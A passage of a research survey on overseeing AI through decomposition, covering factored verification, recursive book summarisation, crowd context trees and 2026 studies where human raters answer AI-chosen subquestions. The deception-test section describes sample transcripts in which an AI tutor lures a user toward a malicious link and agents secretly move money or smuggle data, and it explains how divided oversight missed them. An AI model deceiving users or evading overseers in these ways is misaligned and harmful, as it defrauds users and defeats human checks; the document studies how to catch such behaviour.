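Ought doesn't seem to have repeated the experiment with people. In a later comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the researcher Wei Dai said the results were not very conclusive and asked whether there had been any more, since he had found nothing newer.

Language models have since taken over the judges' role in related experiments, though none is an exact replication. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, looked for unsupported statements in AI-written summaries. Stuhlmüller had also worked on the film-review experiment. One prompt splits a summary into claims, and others estimate the probability that the source supports each claim. The probability that the whole summary is correct is the product

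P<sub>summary</sub> = P<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>2</sub> × … × P<sub>n</sub>,

on the assumption that the claims are independent. This is a softer weakest-link rule, because one very doubtful claim sinks the summary, but so do many slightly doubtful ones. Ten claims at 95% each multiply to only 60%.

On 4,000 test items, ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time with separate prompts and 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in one go. GPT-4 gained much less, scoring 76.2% with separate prompts and 75.5% when it reasoned about the whole summary in a single prompt. Unlike Ought's judges, the models could consult the source text for each claim, so the experiment divided the claims but not the evidence. George and Stuhlmüller had also asked non-expert contractors to judge academic claims. The contractors agreed with each other on only 38% of the unsupported claims, so people's disagreement wasn't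 limited to film reviews.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a strict weakest-link rule on mathematical proofs. A model first checks the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter. The proof is rejected if any of these seven checks reports an error. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, GPT-5-mini caught 82% of the faulty proofs this way, compared with about 66% in a single check of the whole proof. It also accepted fewer of the correct proofs, 85.0% compared with 91.7%.

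That is a much smaller loss than independent errors would cause. If each of seven checks independently accepted 91.7% of correct proofs, only 55% would pass all seven. The model may have objected to the same proofs repeatedly, sometimes with good reason. Huang and colleagues examined 20 supposedly correct proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and found that ten contained critical errors the human graders had missed. Only four of the objections were nonsense, compared with 18 of 20 for a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A rule that lets any judge veto an answer therefore rejects many more correct answers when the judges are poor.

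*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of isolation. GPT-5.4 mini looked for errors in 200 competition proofs with 1,860 steps in total. It did worse when it saw only the problem and one step than when it judged the same step with the whole solution in view. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which also counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, because an isolated judge can't see earlier errors.

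The paper's own method divides the proof more carefully. A model rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and separate calls check the blocks. A final call compares the objections with the original proof to decide which are real. The method found about as many errors as undivided judging and flagged 28% fewer sound steps by mistake. On a harder set of 16 research-level proofs, with a stronger model, it found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% for undivided judging, at about the same precision.

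The final call mattered because it could reject objections from the block checks. When Barkallah and colleagues told it to accept them all, the results on the competition proofs fell below those of undivided judging.

The rewriting helps because a mathematical premise usually fits in a sentence. One proof showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A judge who receives the exact wording of the earlier result can catch this mistake without the rest of the proof. Nobody has shown how to write a similar premise for the tone of the paragraph about Ruth.

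Checking statements one at a time can miss errors that arise from how they are combined. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that language models sometimes write paragraphs in which each fact is verifiable but the combination is false, because the name in the paragraph is ambiguous. For example, a biography might combine the birthplace of one John Smith with the career of another. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, deliberately arranged true statements into misleading stories. Methods that check one fact at a time did poorly, but so did models that judged the whole text with all the statements in front of them. Both scored below 65% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

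## Understanding a whole book from summaries of its parts

Checking statements one at a time misses faults in how they fit together, but a long novel has too many statements for anyone to compare them all. One alternative is to summarise the parts, then summarise the summaries, until a page or so covers the book. The material is a story, as in *Mechanical Novel*, but the workers have to understand it rather than write it, which is closer to what overseers do.

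### The snow in *Hard Feelings*

In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) tried this with crowd workers and a 4,193-word crime story, *Hard Feelings* by Barbara D'Amato. Two police officers are accused of leaving a man to die in a burning flat. One of them, Figueroa, says his forehead felt cold, so he was already dead. Her partner, Bennis, says he was still warm. At the end, Figueroa clears them both with two cups of water, one hot and one cold. She had been feeling her way along a hot wall when she touched the dead man, so he seemed cold. Bennis had just come in from the street, where he had slapped handfuls of snow onto another man's burning jacket, so the same body seemed warm to his chilled hands.

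Someone who reads only the street scene learns that Bennis is quick and brave, and the snow seems to be there to cool a burn. The workers had to rate how important each scene is to the story, and this scene's importance depends on the ending.

Verroios and Bernstein cut the story into 29 scenes and had the crowd work in two phases:

1. **Up the tree.** Workers each summarised four neighbouring scenes. Others took three groups at a time, voted for the best summary of each, and wrote a new one that combined them, until one summary covered the whole story. Workers also passed up the most representative scene from each group, so that people higher in the tree could look at some of the original text.
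2. **Down the tree.** New workers read the summaries on the path from the top of the tree to their own place in it. They described the most important event in each item below and rated it from 1 to 7. At the bottom, the items were the original scenes.

Workers use rating scales differently and tend to overrate whatever they have just read, so the software adjusts each rating:

adjusted rating = (rating ÷ the worker's highest rating in that group) × μ,

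where μ is the average adjusted rating that other workers gave the group as a whole. If a worker gives three scenes 3, 3 and 6, and μ is 0.5, the scenes get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. No scene can score higher than the group it belongs to.

Four experienced freelance reviewers read the whole story and ranked the scenes, and their average ranking served as the right answer. Verroios and Bernstein did the same with a 104-minute film and compared four conditions:

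| Condition | What workers had when they rated a scene | Cost, story | Cost, film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Four neighbouring scenes | $22 | $60 |
| Top summary only | The scenes and the top summary | not given | not given |
| Context tree | The scenes and all the summaries above them | $70 | $210 |
| Global | The whole story or film | $40 | $80 |

The tree did much better than the local condition. With up to eight of the film's scenes to choose, the tree's choices matched the reviewers' 200% to 300% more often. For the story, the advantage was about 50%. The tree also came close to the global condition. With six scenes to choose, the two differed significantly for the story but not for the film. The top summary alone was nearly as good as the full tree for the story, because it mentioned almost every important event. For the film it left out more, and the full tree did clearly better.

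Verroios and Bernstein built one tree for each work, collected ten ratings per item, and drew all the samples for their significance tests from those ten. The tests therefore suggest that other raters would have agreed about this story and this film, but not that the method would work on other stories or films.

The tree also cost more than having four workers take in everything. For the film it even cost more than the experienced reviewers, who charged $160. Verroios and Bernstein estimate the effort as

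r × T × [2n + 3(n − 1)/(b − 1)],

where r workers do each task, n is the number of scenes, T is the minutes each one takes, and b is how many items a summary combines. When b is 4, this is about 3rTn, while r people who each read everything spend only rTn. So the tree triples the labour. What it offers in return is that nobody has to read the whole work and many people can read at once, which could be worth the price for a 2,000-page serial but not for a story that takes twenty minutes.

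### A tree for whole novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built a similar tree with a language model in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), and presented it as a way to oversee work that people can't easily check. They used GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces. The model summarised each piece, then combined 10 to 13 of those summaries into one, repeating this until it had a summary of the whole book. With each piece, it also received as many summaries of the preceding text as would fit.

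To train the model, labellers either wrote a summary for one place in the tree, called a node, or chose the better of two summaries by the model. They judged a summary only against the text that the model had received at that node. Near the top of the tree, that text was itself a set of summaries, so a labeller could approve an accurate summary of an inaccurate one. But a labeller took only 10 to 15 minutes to write one summary or compare three, whereas reading a whole book took over 12 hours and summarising it took another hour.

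For the final test, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's out of 7. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, but more than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, a score human summaries sometimes got too. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out that he became president.

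The model also confused characters. The novel *In an Instant* is narrated by a dead girl, Finn. In one summary, which the labellers rated 2, Finn's friend Mo dies in the crash instead, then appears at a wedding and notices her mother standing alone. This is the same kind of error as the dead mother in *The Blue Elephant*. The model may make it because a passage narrated by "I" rarely gives the narrator's name.

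Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that build up from one level to the next. This counts against the hope of Mai and colleagues that good pieces will make a good whole. However, the two scores aren't quite comparable, because raters of whole-book summaries had read the book and could notice more. We also can't tell how much of the gap between the model and the human readers came from dividing the book, because GPT-3 couldn't read a whole book at once.

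### Where the snow disappears

Suppose Wu and colleagues' model summarised a 100,000-word novel in which the fire from *Hard Feelings* came early and the cups of water came in the last chapter. The bottom node covering the fire would receive about 450 words of the novel and could summarise them in up to 128 tokens, or nearly 100 words, which is enough to include "Bennis rolls the burning man in the snow".

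The next node up condenses about 12 such summaries into at most 192 tokens. Each gets about 16 tokens, or about a dozen words for the entire fire scene. A good summary might say that two officers rescue a mother and child from a burning flat, and omit the snow. One level higher, each original piece gets about four tokens.

Nobody made a mistake here. The labellers had instructions to mark down summaries that included small details for no good reason, and the snow is a small detail at that node. The summaries that came with each piece covered only earlier events, so neither the model nor the labeller could know how the book ends.

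The final summary might still get the solution right, because Figueroa mentions the snow again in her explanation. But a reader of the summaries couldn't check that explanation. If the fire scene said that Bennis was wearing thick gloves, the explanation would fail, but the summary that omits the snow would have omitted the gloves too. An overseer who reads a summary of an AI's long report could similarly miss that the report's conclusion relies on something an earlier page contradicts.

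Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, propose a way to measure such losses. They write N questions about a text at a given level of detail and count how many, k, the summary can answer. The loss is

D = N − k.

This makes it possible to compare summaries of different lengths, but questions at the same level all count equally, so a question about the snow would count no more than one about the colour of the burning jacket.

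A detail is more likely to be kept if the workers know what to look for. Wu and colleagues tried giving every node in the tree a question about the book and asking for either an answer or a summary of the relevant information. In a sample of 100 questions, the final text correctly answered 29, compared with 10 when the nodes had no question. With the question "Why did the body feel warm to one officer and cold to the other?", the snow would be relevant information at the bottom node. But the model has to go through the whole book again for each new question.

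*Context Trees* kept the snow because the workers in the second phase went back to the original scenes after reading how the story ends. Both these workers and the reviewers put the street scene and the hot wall scene in their top five. It helped that the fire was obviously important. If the snow had appeared in a dull subplot, workers higher in the tree might have given its whole group a low rating from the summary, and the clue would then have been rated low too, because no scene can be rated above its group.

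### Whole books and chunks

Many models can now take in a whole novel at once, so reading in parts can be compared with reading the whole. Models did poorly at first. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested them by giving them entire recent novels and asking them to verify claims about the books. The models scored 59.8% on pairs of claims that a single sentence could settle and 41.6% on pairs that required reasoning about the whole book. By August 2025, models had "largely conquered" the public part of that test, according to *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025).

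Reading in chunks can still be better. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, compared the two methods on inputs of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Chunks did as well or better on answering questions, summarising and finding numbers. They did worse at inferring characters from dialogue, where the clues are spread through the text. Xu and colleagues describe what remains of a perfect score as a product:

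ρ = ρ<sub>task</sub> × ρ<sub>agg</sub> × ρ<sub>model</sub>.

The three factors measure how much quality survives dividing the task, combining the answers, and the workers' own mistakes. Better workers can't make up for a low ρ<sub>task</sub>, but a well-chosen subquestion can raise it. For example, to find the second-smallest number in a long list, each worker should report the two smallest numbers in its chunk, because the two smallest in the whole list could be in the same chunk. These experiments used GPT-4o and other models from 2024, which lose track of long texts more easily than current ones, so reading the whole text at once may work better now.

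A newer test shows that the effect of dividing a document can depend heavily on whether the evidence is in one passage or several. *ChunkRank* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 either a whole document or pieces of 256 tokens. On questions that one passage can answer, the model scored 35.0 with whole documents and 36.0 with pieces. On 136 questions that need several passages, it scored 55.1 with whole documents and 34.6 with pieces. The documents were much shorter than books, and the divided method took the first answer that any piece produced, without combining evidence from different pieces. A method that combined evidence might lose much less.

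A model can answer at least some questions about a novel as well from the right passages as from the full book. In *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 books, using passages that earlier searches had identified as evidence. A model given about two relevant chunks per question scored 52.9, while a model given the full book, about 69 chunks, scored 50.8. However, it is hard to find those relevant chunks without already knowing what matters.

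Detective novels make that especially hard. In *Beyond Linear Context*, Fu (2026) asked a small model 234 multiple-choice questions about thirty of them. It got 40% right without any of the text, 46% with only the end of the book, 51% with a compressed version of the whole book, and 52% with passages found by a search. The best method, which followed a map of the characters and events, reached 54%, but it was not significantly better than any other way of reading after correction for multiple comparisons. Fu didn't test the model on the full text. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) found that reading selected passages worked as well as reading the full text for articles and stories of about 5,000 tokens, but it leaves the same comparison on whole books for future work.

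Another problem is that models may remember famous books, so a model that seems to have connected two distant chapters may have read about the connection elsewhere. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that summaries written with the full text were usually better than summaries from memory, but that the summaries from memory were often better for some books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*.

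Yu and colleagues avoided this by inventing backstories for characters and asking whether each one fits the novel. In 88% of cases the answer depends on evidence from several parts of the book. The best model scored 65, and people scored 82 on a smaller set. Yu and colleagues argue that such reasoning is hard to divide into subquestions, but part of the work in one of their examples would divide easily. A backstory has Faria, in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, study medicine in India, and they reject it partly because he never shows any medical knowledge. No single passage contradicts the backstory, but separate readers could each check one chapter for signs of medical knowledge, and their answers would be easy to combine. It is harder to divide the work of deciding to look for those signs and judging that Dumas would have shown Faria's medical knowledge if he had any.

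A model can also look at some of a text before deciding how to divide it. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model search a long input with code and call copies of itself on the parts it chooses. With GPT-5, this scored a median of 26% higher than condensing the input to make it fit. The tasks didn't involve novels, but the method resembles iterated amplification in that the model chooses how to divide the text.

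Even with access to the whole text, models fail on some questions. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025), models searched an entire novel for the quotation that a critic had used to support a claim, and they struggled with subtle cues. In a case from *ClueWeaver* (2026), a character says "The cup is empty". The system found the line by checking segments separately, but neither it nor a model that answered directly understood what the line implied.

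### Sending the overview back down

The method of Li and colleagues is the closest recent counterpart to the second phase of *Context Trees*. A model summarises a novel from the bottom up, and another model receives that summary along with a few passages from the book. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-72B on five sets of questions about long stories:

| What the model received | Average score |
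|---|---|
| Summary only | 55.6 |
| Passages only | 59.5 |
| Passages and summary | 64.7 |
| Passages and summary, with the summary also guiding the search | 67.9 |

The summary often lacks the answer, but it helps the model interpret passages that contain it. The summary doesn't need to be very good, since those written by a much smaller model worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's. The last row also reflects special training for the search model, so the summary alone doesn't explain that result.

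An overview corrects mistakes that come from reading a passage out of context. When summarizing *Pride and Prejudice*, Wu and colleagues' model read that someone had asked for a character's hand and reported a marriage proposal, but the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. Even a one-line summary of the chapter could have prevented this. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) instead passes excerpts of the original text up to each merging step, where the model can use them alongside the summaries or in place of them.

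But an overview can only include what was in the summaries it was built from. Wu and colleagues give the example of a resentment that builds through many small remarks, none important enough for a chapter summary. If no summary mentions the resentment, the workers at the bottom won't know to look for it, however carefully they read the overview.

Some system or group of people must also process the whole book before anyone can use the overview. That work is easier to justify for a document that overseers will examine repeatedly, because the same overview can help answer many questions.

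With an overview, the tasks are still small, and workers on the way down can do them all at the same time without consulting each other. But the tasks are no longer self-contained in Ought's strict sense, because every worker knows roughly what the whole is about.

A shared overview also makes the workers' mistakes less independent. If the top summary of *Hard Feelings* wrongly said that the man was alive when the officers left him, everyone below would read the scenes with that in mind, and averaging their answers or taking a majority vote wouldn't correct the error. When the overview is an AI's summary of its own work, one misleading sentence could affect every assessor.

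## Human raters who answer subquestions about AI outputs

Film reviews and novels are only stand-ins for the AI outputs that overseers would have to judge. Two studies from 2026 come closer to the real task. In them, people answered subquestions that helped decide, for example, whether an AI assistant was deceiving its user. An AI model chose the subquestions and combined the answers in both studies, whereas iterated amplification gives those jobs to a person, at least at first.

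### Sending uncertain subtasks to people

Xu and colleagues published the first of these studies in May 2026. Their method, subtask delegation, works like this:

1. GPT-5-mini splits a question into subtasks, about nine on average. It answers each one and rates its own confidence from 0 to 1.
2. A human participant must answer every subtask for which the model's confidence is below 0.8, and may also correct the others.
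3. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final one.

About one in five subtasks went to people who had experience rating AI outputs but weren't specialists in the subjects. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

Xu and colleagues tried delegation on 191 questions from eight existing tests. They picked the questions about which the model was least confident, since human help should matter most there, and kept 122 of them for the final results. Usually three people worked on each question and the majority answer counted. Other participants answered the same questions whole, so this experiment has the undivided baseline that Ought's lacked. These are the numbers of correct answers, which follow from the percentages in the paper:

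| Test | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
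| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Compared with people alone, delegation raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four questions) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two questions). It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on GPQA (five questions). With so few questions per test, a couple of lucky or unlucky answers could change the results considerably.

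The overall loss comes entirely from the 17 deception transcripts. On the other 105 questions, delegation produced 36 correct answers and people alone produced 34.

### Where the gains came from

FACTS Search gives the best evidence that dividing a question can help. Its harder questions, such as which politician joined a council in the year that two other things happened, chain several facts together. People answered nearly half of the subtasks, each of which they could look up without knowing the rest. Delegation did better than either the people or the model alone.

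The gain on QuALITY is harder to credit to the participants, because only 0.5% of its subtasks went to them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks helped by directing attention to the relevant passages. But the model alone answered ten questions correctly, the same number as with delegation, so perhaps the model's reading of the story replaced the participants' reading. People who answered alone had to read a long story, and the screen warned them when they had spent ten minutes on a question. The 25-point gain may mostly reflect how much faster the model reads.

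Delegation led to solutions to two questions from Humanity's Last Exam that nobody had solved when working on the whole question, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles. The subtasks helped people with no background in the subject by giving them something definite to search for, but two questions are too few to show how often this would happen.

### The question that nobody asked

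The deception tests consist of conversations and work logs, and the question is always whether the AI assistant's behaviour is suspicious. The paper's introduction gives the change on these tests as zero points, but the detailed results give an accuracy of zero, a fall of 57 points on Hidden Agenda, 17 on SHADE-Arena and 100 on Web of Lies.

Xu and colleagues read the subtasks to find out why. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, an AI tutor talked to a user about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks about gardening, such as weeds and how to keep cats away. In a SHADE-Arena log, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The 14 subtasks covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the model was confident about all of them, so none went to a person. For Web of Lies, the subtasks included checking the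 false claim the assistant was promoting. But the ones that went to people were about sources and other possible motives, and none directly addressed whether the assistant was being deceptive.

A participant could have answered every gardening question correctly without helping to catch the tutor. Participants could see the original question next to the subtasks, so they weren't isolated the way Ought's judges were. But they answered questions about the subtasks, and GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer.

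A score of zero out of 17 is strange for a yes-or-no question, since random guessing would get about half right. Honest conversations make up about a third of each deception test, so always answering "not suspicious" would have got several right, unless nearly all of the 17 happened to be deceptive. The final answers may not have addressed the question. If so, the zeros show that the question was lost during the procedure, and they are very weak evidence about people's ability to detect deception by working in pieces.

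Other participants saw the whole transcript with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. They judged 13 of the 17 transcripts correctly, compared with 9 for people without help. So the transcripts weren't impossible to judge, and AI help didn't necessarily make people's judgments worse.

Here the overseers had already written the right question and the model left it out, whereas in *The Blue Elephant* someone would have had to think of asking whether the mother was alive. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks that evaluate the assistant, such as checking whether its behaviour in one passage fits its stated goal. A stronger model than GPT-5-mini might not need this instruction. Xu and colleagues also suggest showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

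Even with better subtasks, deciding which ones people should answer would still be a problem. On 306 deception transcripts, the model's confidence in its verdict was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If its confidence in subtasks is equally uninformative, sending people only the low-confidence ones will miss many of the model's mistakes.

### Chemistry questions and logic puzzles

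The loss on GPQA looks more like the problem that crowdsourcing researchers described. The one question that delegation got right was about a chemical synthesis, in which each step follows from the last. According to Xu and colleagues, the other eleven required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, such as interpreting a spectrum while working out the symmetry of a molecule. On some of them, the combined answer was wrong even though the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9.

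GPT-5-mini got four of the twelve questions right when it answered them whole, so dividing them may have led to some wrong answers. But participants also answered about a fifth of the GPQA subtasks, and few of them are likely to have known much chemistry. The loss compared with people alone may also be exaggerated. The correct answer to every GPQA question was the first option, which gave an advantage to anyone who tended to choose that option, whatever they knew about science. Participants chose the first option 38% of the time on GPQA, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice tests.

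Some BIG-Bench puzzles show more clearly how a division can leave out the hard part. In a typical one, Ann says that Ben is lying, Ben says that Carl is lying, and so on, and the question is who tells the truth. GPT-5-mini made a subtask of translating each statement into formal logic, which it did with complete confidence. It made no subtask for working out which statements can be true together. That step depends on all the others, and it was left to the final call that combined the answers, where no person could help.

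### Did the participants see the model's answers?

Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about whether participants saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. When describing the method and the screen, they write that participants saw the proposed answer to each subtask. When analyzing the results, they write that participants answered the subtasks without seeing the model's answers.

The difference matters because they use the results to argue that delegation carries a lower risk of overreliance, which is accepting an AI's answer when one shouldn't. They compared questions that the model alone got right with questions that it got wrong. If participants copied the model, delegation should have raised their accuracy on the questions it got right. Instead, accuracy on those questions fell from 43.5% for people alone to 35.8% with delegation, and it hardly changed on the questions the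 model got wrong.

However, 14 of the 46 questions that the model got right were deception transcripts, and delegation failed on all of those for another reason. On the other 32, accuracy with delegation was about 52%, so the comparison can't rule out that participants deferred to the model on those questions, whatever they saw on the screen.

### Stating the objective

Shi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, published a larger study in October 2026, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions from eight tests related to AI safety. Their version of the method, iterative subtask delegation, is meant to keep the original question in view. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, first writes out the overall objective, then writes why each subtask is relevant and what in the material supports it.

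They also changed how the model measures its confidence. It answers each subtask several times, and its confidence is the share of those answers that agree. The rater can edit the confident answers, which are already filled in, and has to fill in the rest. The model can then split unresolved subtasks further, or combine the answers into a final response for the rater to review, whereas in the earlier study the model decided the final answer.

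The total failure on deception did not recur. Both studies used SHADE-Arena. On its 106 transcripts, raters with delegation were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 61% for raters without help. On 371 questions from Liar's Bench, where raters judge whether an assistant's last message is deceptive, they were right 48.0% of the time with delegation and 46.9% without it.

These results fit the diagnosis that the earlier method had lost the question. In *Mechanical Novel*, too, a stated goal helped workers find a fault in a plot. But Shi and colleagues also changed the model, the number of rounds and the rater's role in the final answer, so the stated objective may not explain all of the improvement. The earlier 17 transcripts were also ones on which the model's uncertainty was unusually high.

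The results also don't show that people detect deception well with subquestions. Gemini alone scored 71.7% on SHADE-Arena, the same as the raters it assisted. On Liar's Bench, a yes-or-no test, both groups of raters did slightly worse than random guessing. The SHADE-Arena labels are imperfect too. They seem to record whether an agent succeeded in its secret task, so an agent that tried and failed can count as innocent. Shi and colleagues found one transcript labelled innocent in which the agent had in fact smuggled data out, as the model had flagged.

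### More correct answers, fewer corrections

Over all eight tests, raters without help were right 62.5% of the time and raters with delegation 64.5%. This small gain hides a large loss. On questions that Gemini alone got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions that Gemini got right, it rose by 11.5 points. Overall accuracy combines the two:

accuracy = p × q<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) × q<sub>0</sub>,

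where p is the share of questions that the model gets right, q<sub>1</sub> is the raters' accuracy on those questions, and q<sub>0</sub> is their accuracy on the rest. For every 1,000 questions, the figures from Shi and colleagues work out like this:

| Correct answers by raters | Gemini right (634 questions) | Gemini wrong (366 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
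| With delegation | 565 | 80 | 645 |

Someone who copied Gemini every time would score 634, almost as high as the raters with delegation, but would correct none of its errors. Overseers ask people to check an AI because they want its errors corrected, and delegation lost 52 of the 132 corrections.

The loss could be dangerous where it concerns safety. In one test, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse. With delegation, they became more willing to let the robot go ahead, so their accuracy rose on safe plans but fell from 89.7% to 84.9% on detailed unsafe plans.

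Dividing the questions probably isn't the main reason for the lost corrections, because the same thing happened when raters answered whole questions after seeing up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a reason. Their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In both methods, people saw a model's answers before giving their own.

With delegation, raters often had little left to do. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge that supplied almost a third of the questions, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions, it left no subtask blank.

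One case from Attune, a test in which raters choose the better of two AI replies, shows how this can steer people. A user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but A ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film, while B added a bland introduction and conclusion. The user had preferred A, and so did all three raters without help.

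Gemini's subtasks included whether the user's message mentioned a film, which Gemini had answered "no", and whether reply A contained an irrelevant reference, which it had answered "yes". Another subtask was to decide which reply was better overall, with B already filled in. All three raters who saw these subtasks chose B. Because that last subtask is the original question, the raters were approving a verdict that looked like the result of careful analysis.

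The test left out the earlier conversation, which may well have explained the film, so B could have been a reasonable choice on the evidence raters had. But the raters who chose A hadn't seen that conversation either, so its absence doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed.

### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small. Eleven people made all the unaided judgements of the 640 robot plans, and 43 people judged them with delegation, so a few careful or careless individuals could have affected the results.

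A software fault initially produced most of delegation's apparent advantage on CulturalBench. The software expected answers in a strict format and silently discarded 25.8% of those from raters without help because of small differences in punctuation. It discarded under 0.1% of answers entered through the delegation screen, which enforced the format. The figures above come from the corrected data.

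The lost corrections are harder to attribute to differences between the groups. With every test weighted equally, individual raters' accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell by 10.8 points (95% interval 8.0 to 13.7). Group differences might account for part of this drop, but they would have to make one group worse on Gemini's mistakes and better on everything else.

### Telling the causes apart

Delegation with a stated objective also did not repeat the earlier gain on FACTS Search. On 240 questions, raters were right 80.4% of the time without help and 76.7% with delegation. The questions weren't limited to ones that were difficult for the model, and Gemini could not use a search engine when it wrote and answered the subtasks. But Shi and colleagues describe one case that looks like true interdependence.

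The question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer, neither of whom was named. The answer is Nicolas Winding Refn. To look up the producer's birth year, someone must first decide who the producer is, and that choice has to fit the other two people.

Each of the three raters started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in. One started from a man born in 1909, which points to a director born in 1969, and ended with Thomas Vinterberg. The others started from men born in 1839 and 1863 and reached two more wrong directors. Gemini answered correctly when given the whole question, as did one of the three raters who worked without help. The correct answer, Refn, came up in the first round of the first rater's session but was rejected in a later round of subtasks.

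This case also involves deference, since the raters trusted the facts on the screen. If people defer too much, overseers can hide the model's answers and keep the subquestions. That won't help if the parts depend on one another, because someone then has to consider them together. A lost objective is the easiest problem to fix, because an overseer can read the list of subtasks and see that they are all about gardening.

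To separate these causes properly, an experiment would need one group of raters who know the objective and answer the subtasks with nothing filled in, and another group who answer the whole question without help. If the first group still did worse, that would be better evidence of interdependence. Shi and colleagues didn't include the first group, and the earlier study is a poor substitute because of the contradiction about what participants saw.

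### Showing evidence without a verdict

An earlier experiment did vary what the model showed people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to check the factual accuracy of single sentences from AI answers. An AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each claim, picked out quotes, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the assistant's work, and all of them judged the whole sentence.

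The AI was more accurate than people overall, but on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of raters working alone was right 71.3% of the time. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. When raters saw only the search results and quotes, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on the others.

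The AI then judged the sentences it was confident about, and raters who saw only this evidence judged the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same combination with raters who had no help.

The assistant had divided the sentence into claims in every case, so the extra errors came from showing people its conclusions. This supports the view that deference explains much of what Shi and colleagues found. They recommend showing evidence without a verdict as a starting point for later designs.

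The remedy has limits. Jain and colleagues found that once raters had practised, even the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm. A sentence is also much easier to keep in view than an agent's log, and whoever selects the evidence can leave out something important, as happened with the short quotes about film reviews.

### Specialists who rule out answers

Another way to use people with partial knowledge is to leave the question whole and ask each person only about their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes this approach for tasks that are hard to decompose. Its starting point is that a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. This is close to division by criterion, since every specialist considers the whole case but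 applies only one kind of expertise.

Their procedure needs questions with a fixed list of K possible answers and one specialist for each answer. For each question, a program picks a specialist at random, who answers only whether their own option is the correct one. A "yes" gives the right answer. A "no" rules out one wrong answer, which seems to reveal very little. But over many questions, the ruled-out answers are enough to estimate how often an AI is right:

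A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2),

where A is the AI's estimated accuracy and q is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out.

Suppose there are four options and the AI is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong answers, and the specialist's "no" rules out that answer a third of the time. The AI therefore picks a ruled-out answer on 10% of all questions, so q is 0.9 and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

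The price is a large number of judgements. To match the precision of n fully correct answers, the method needs

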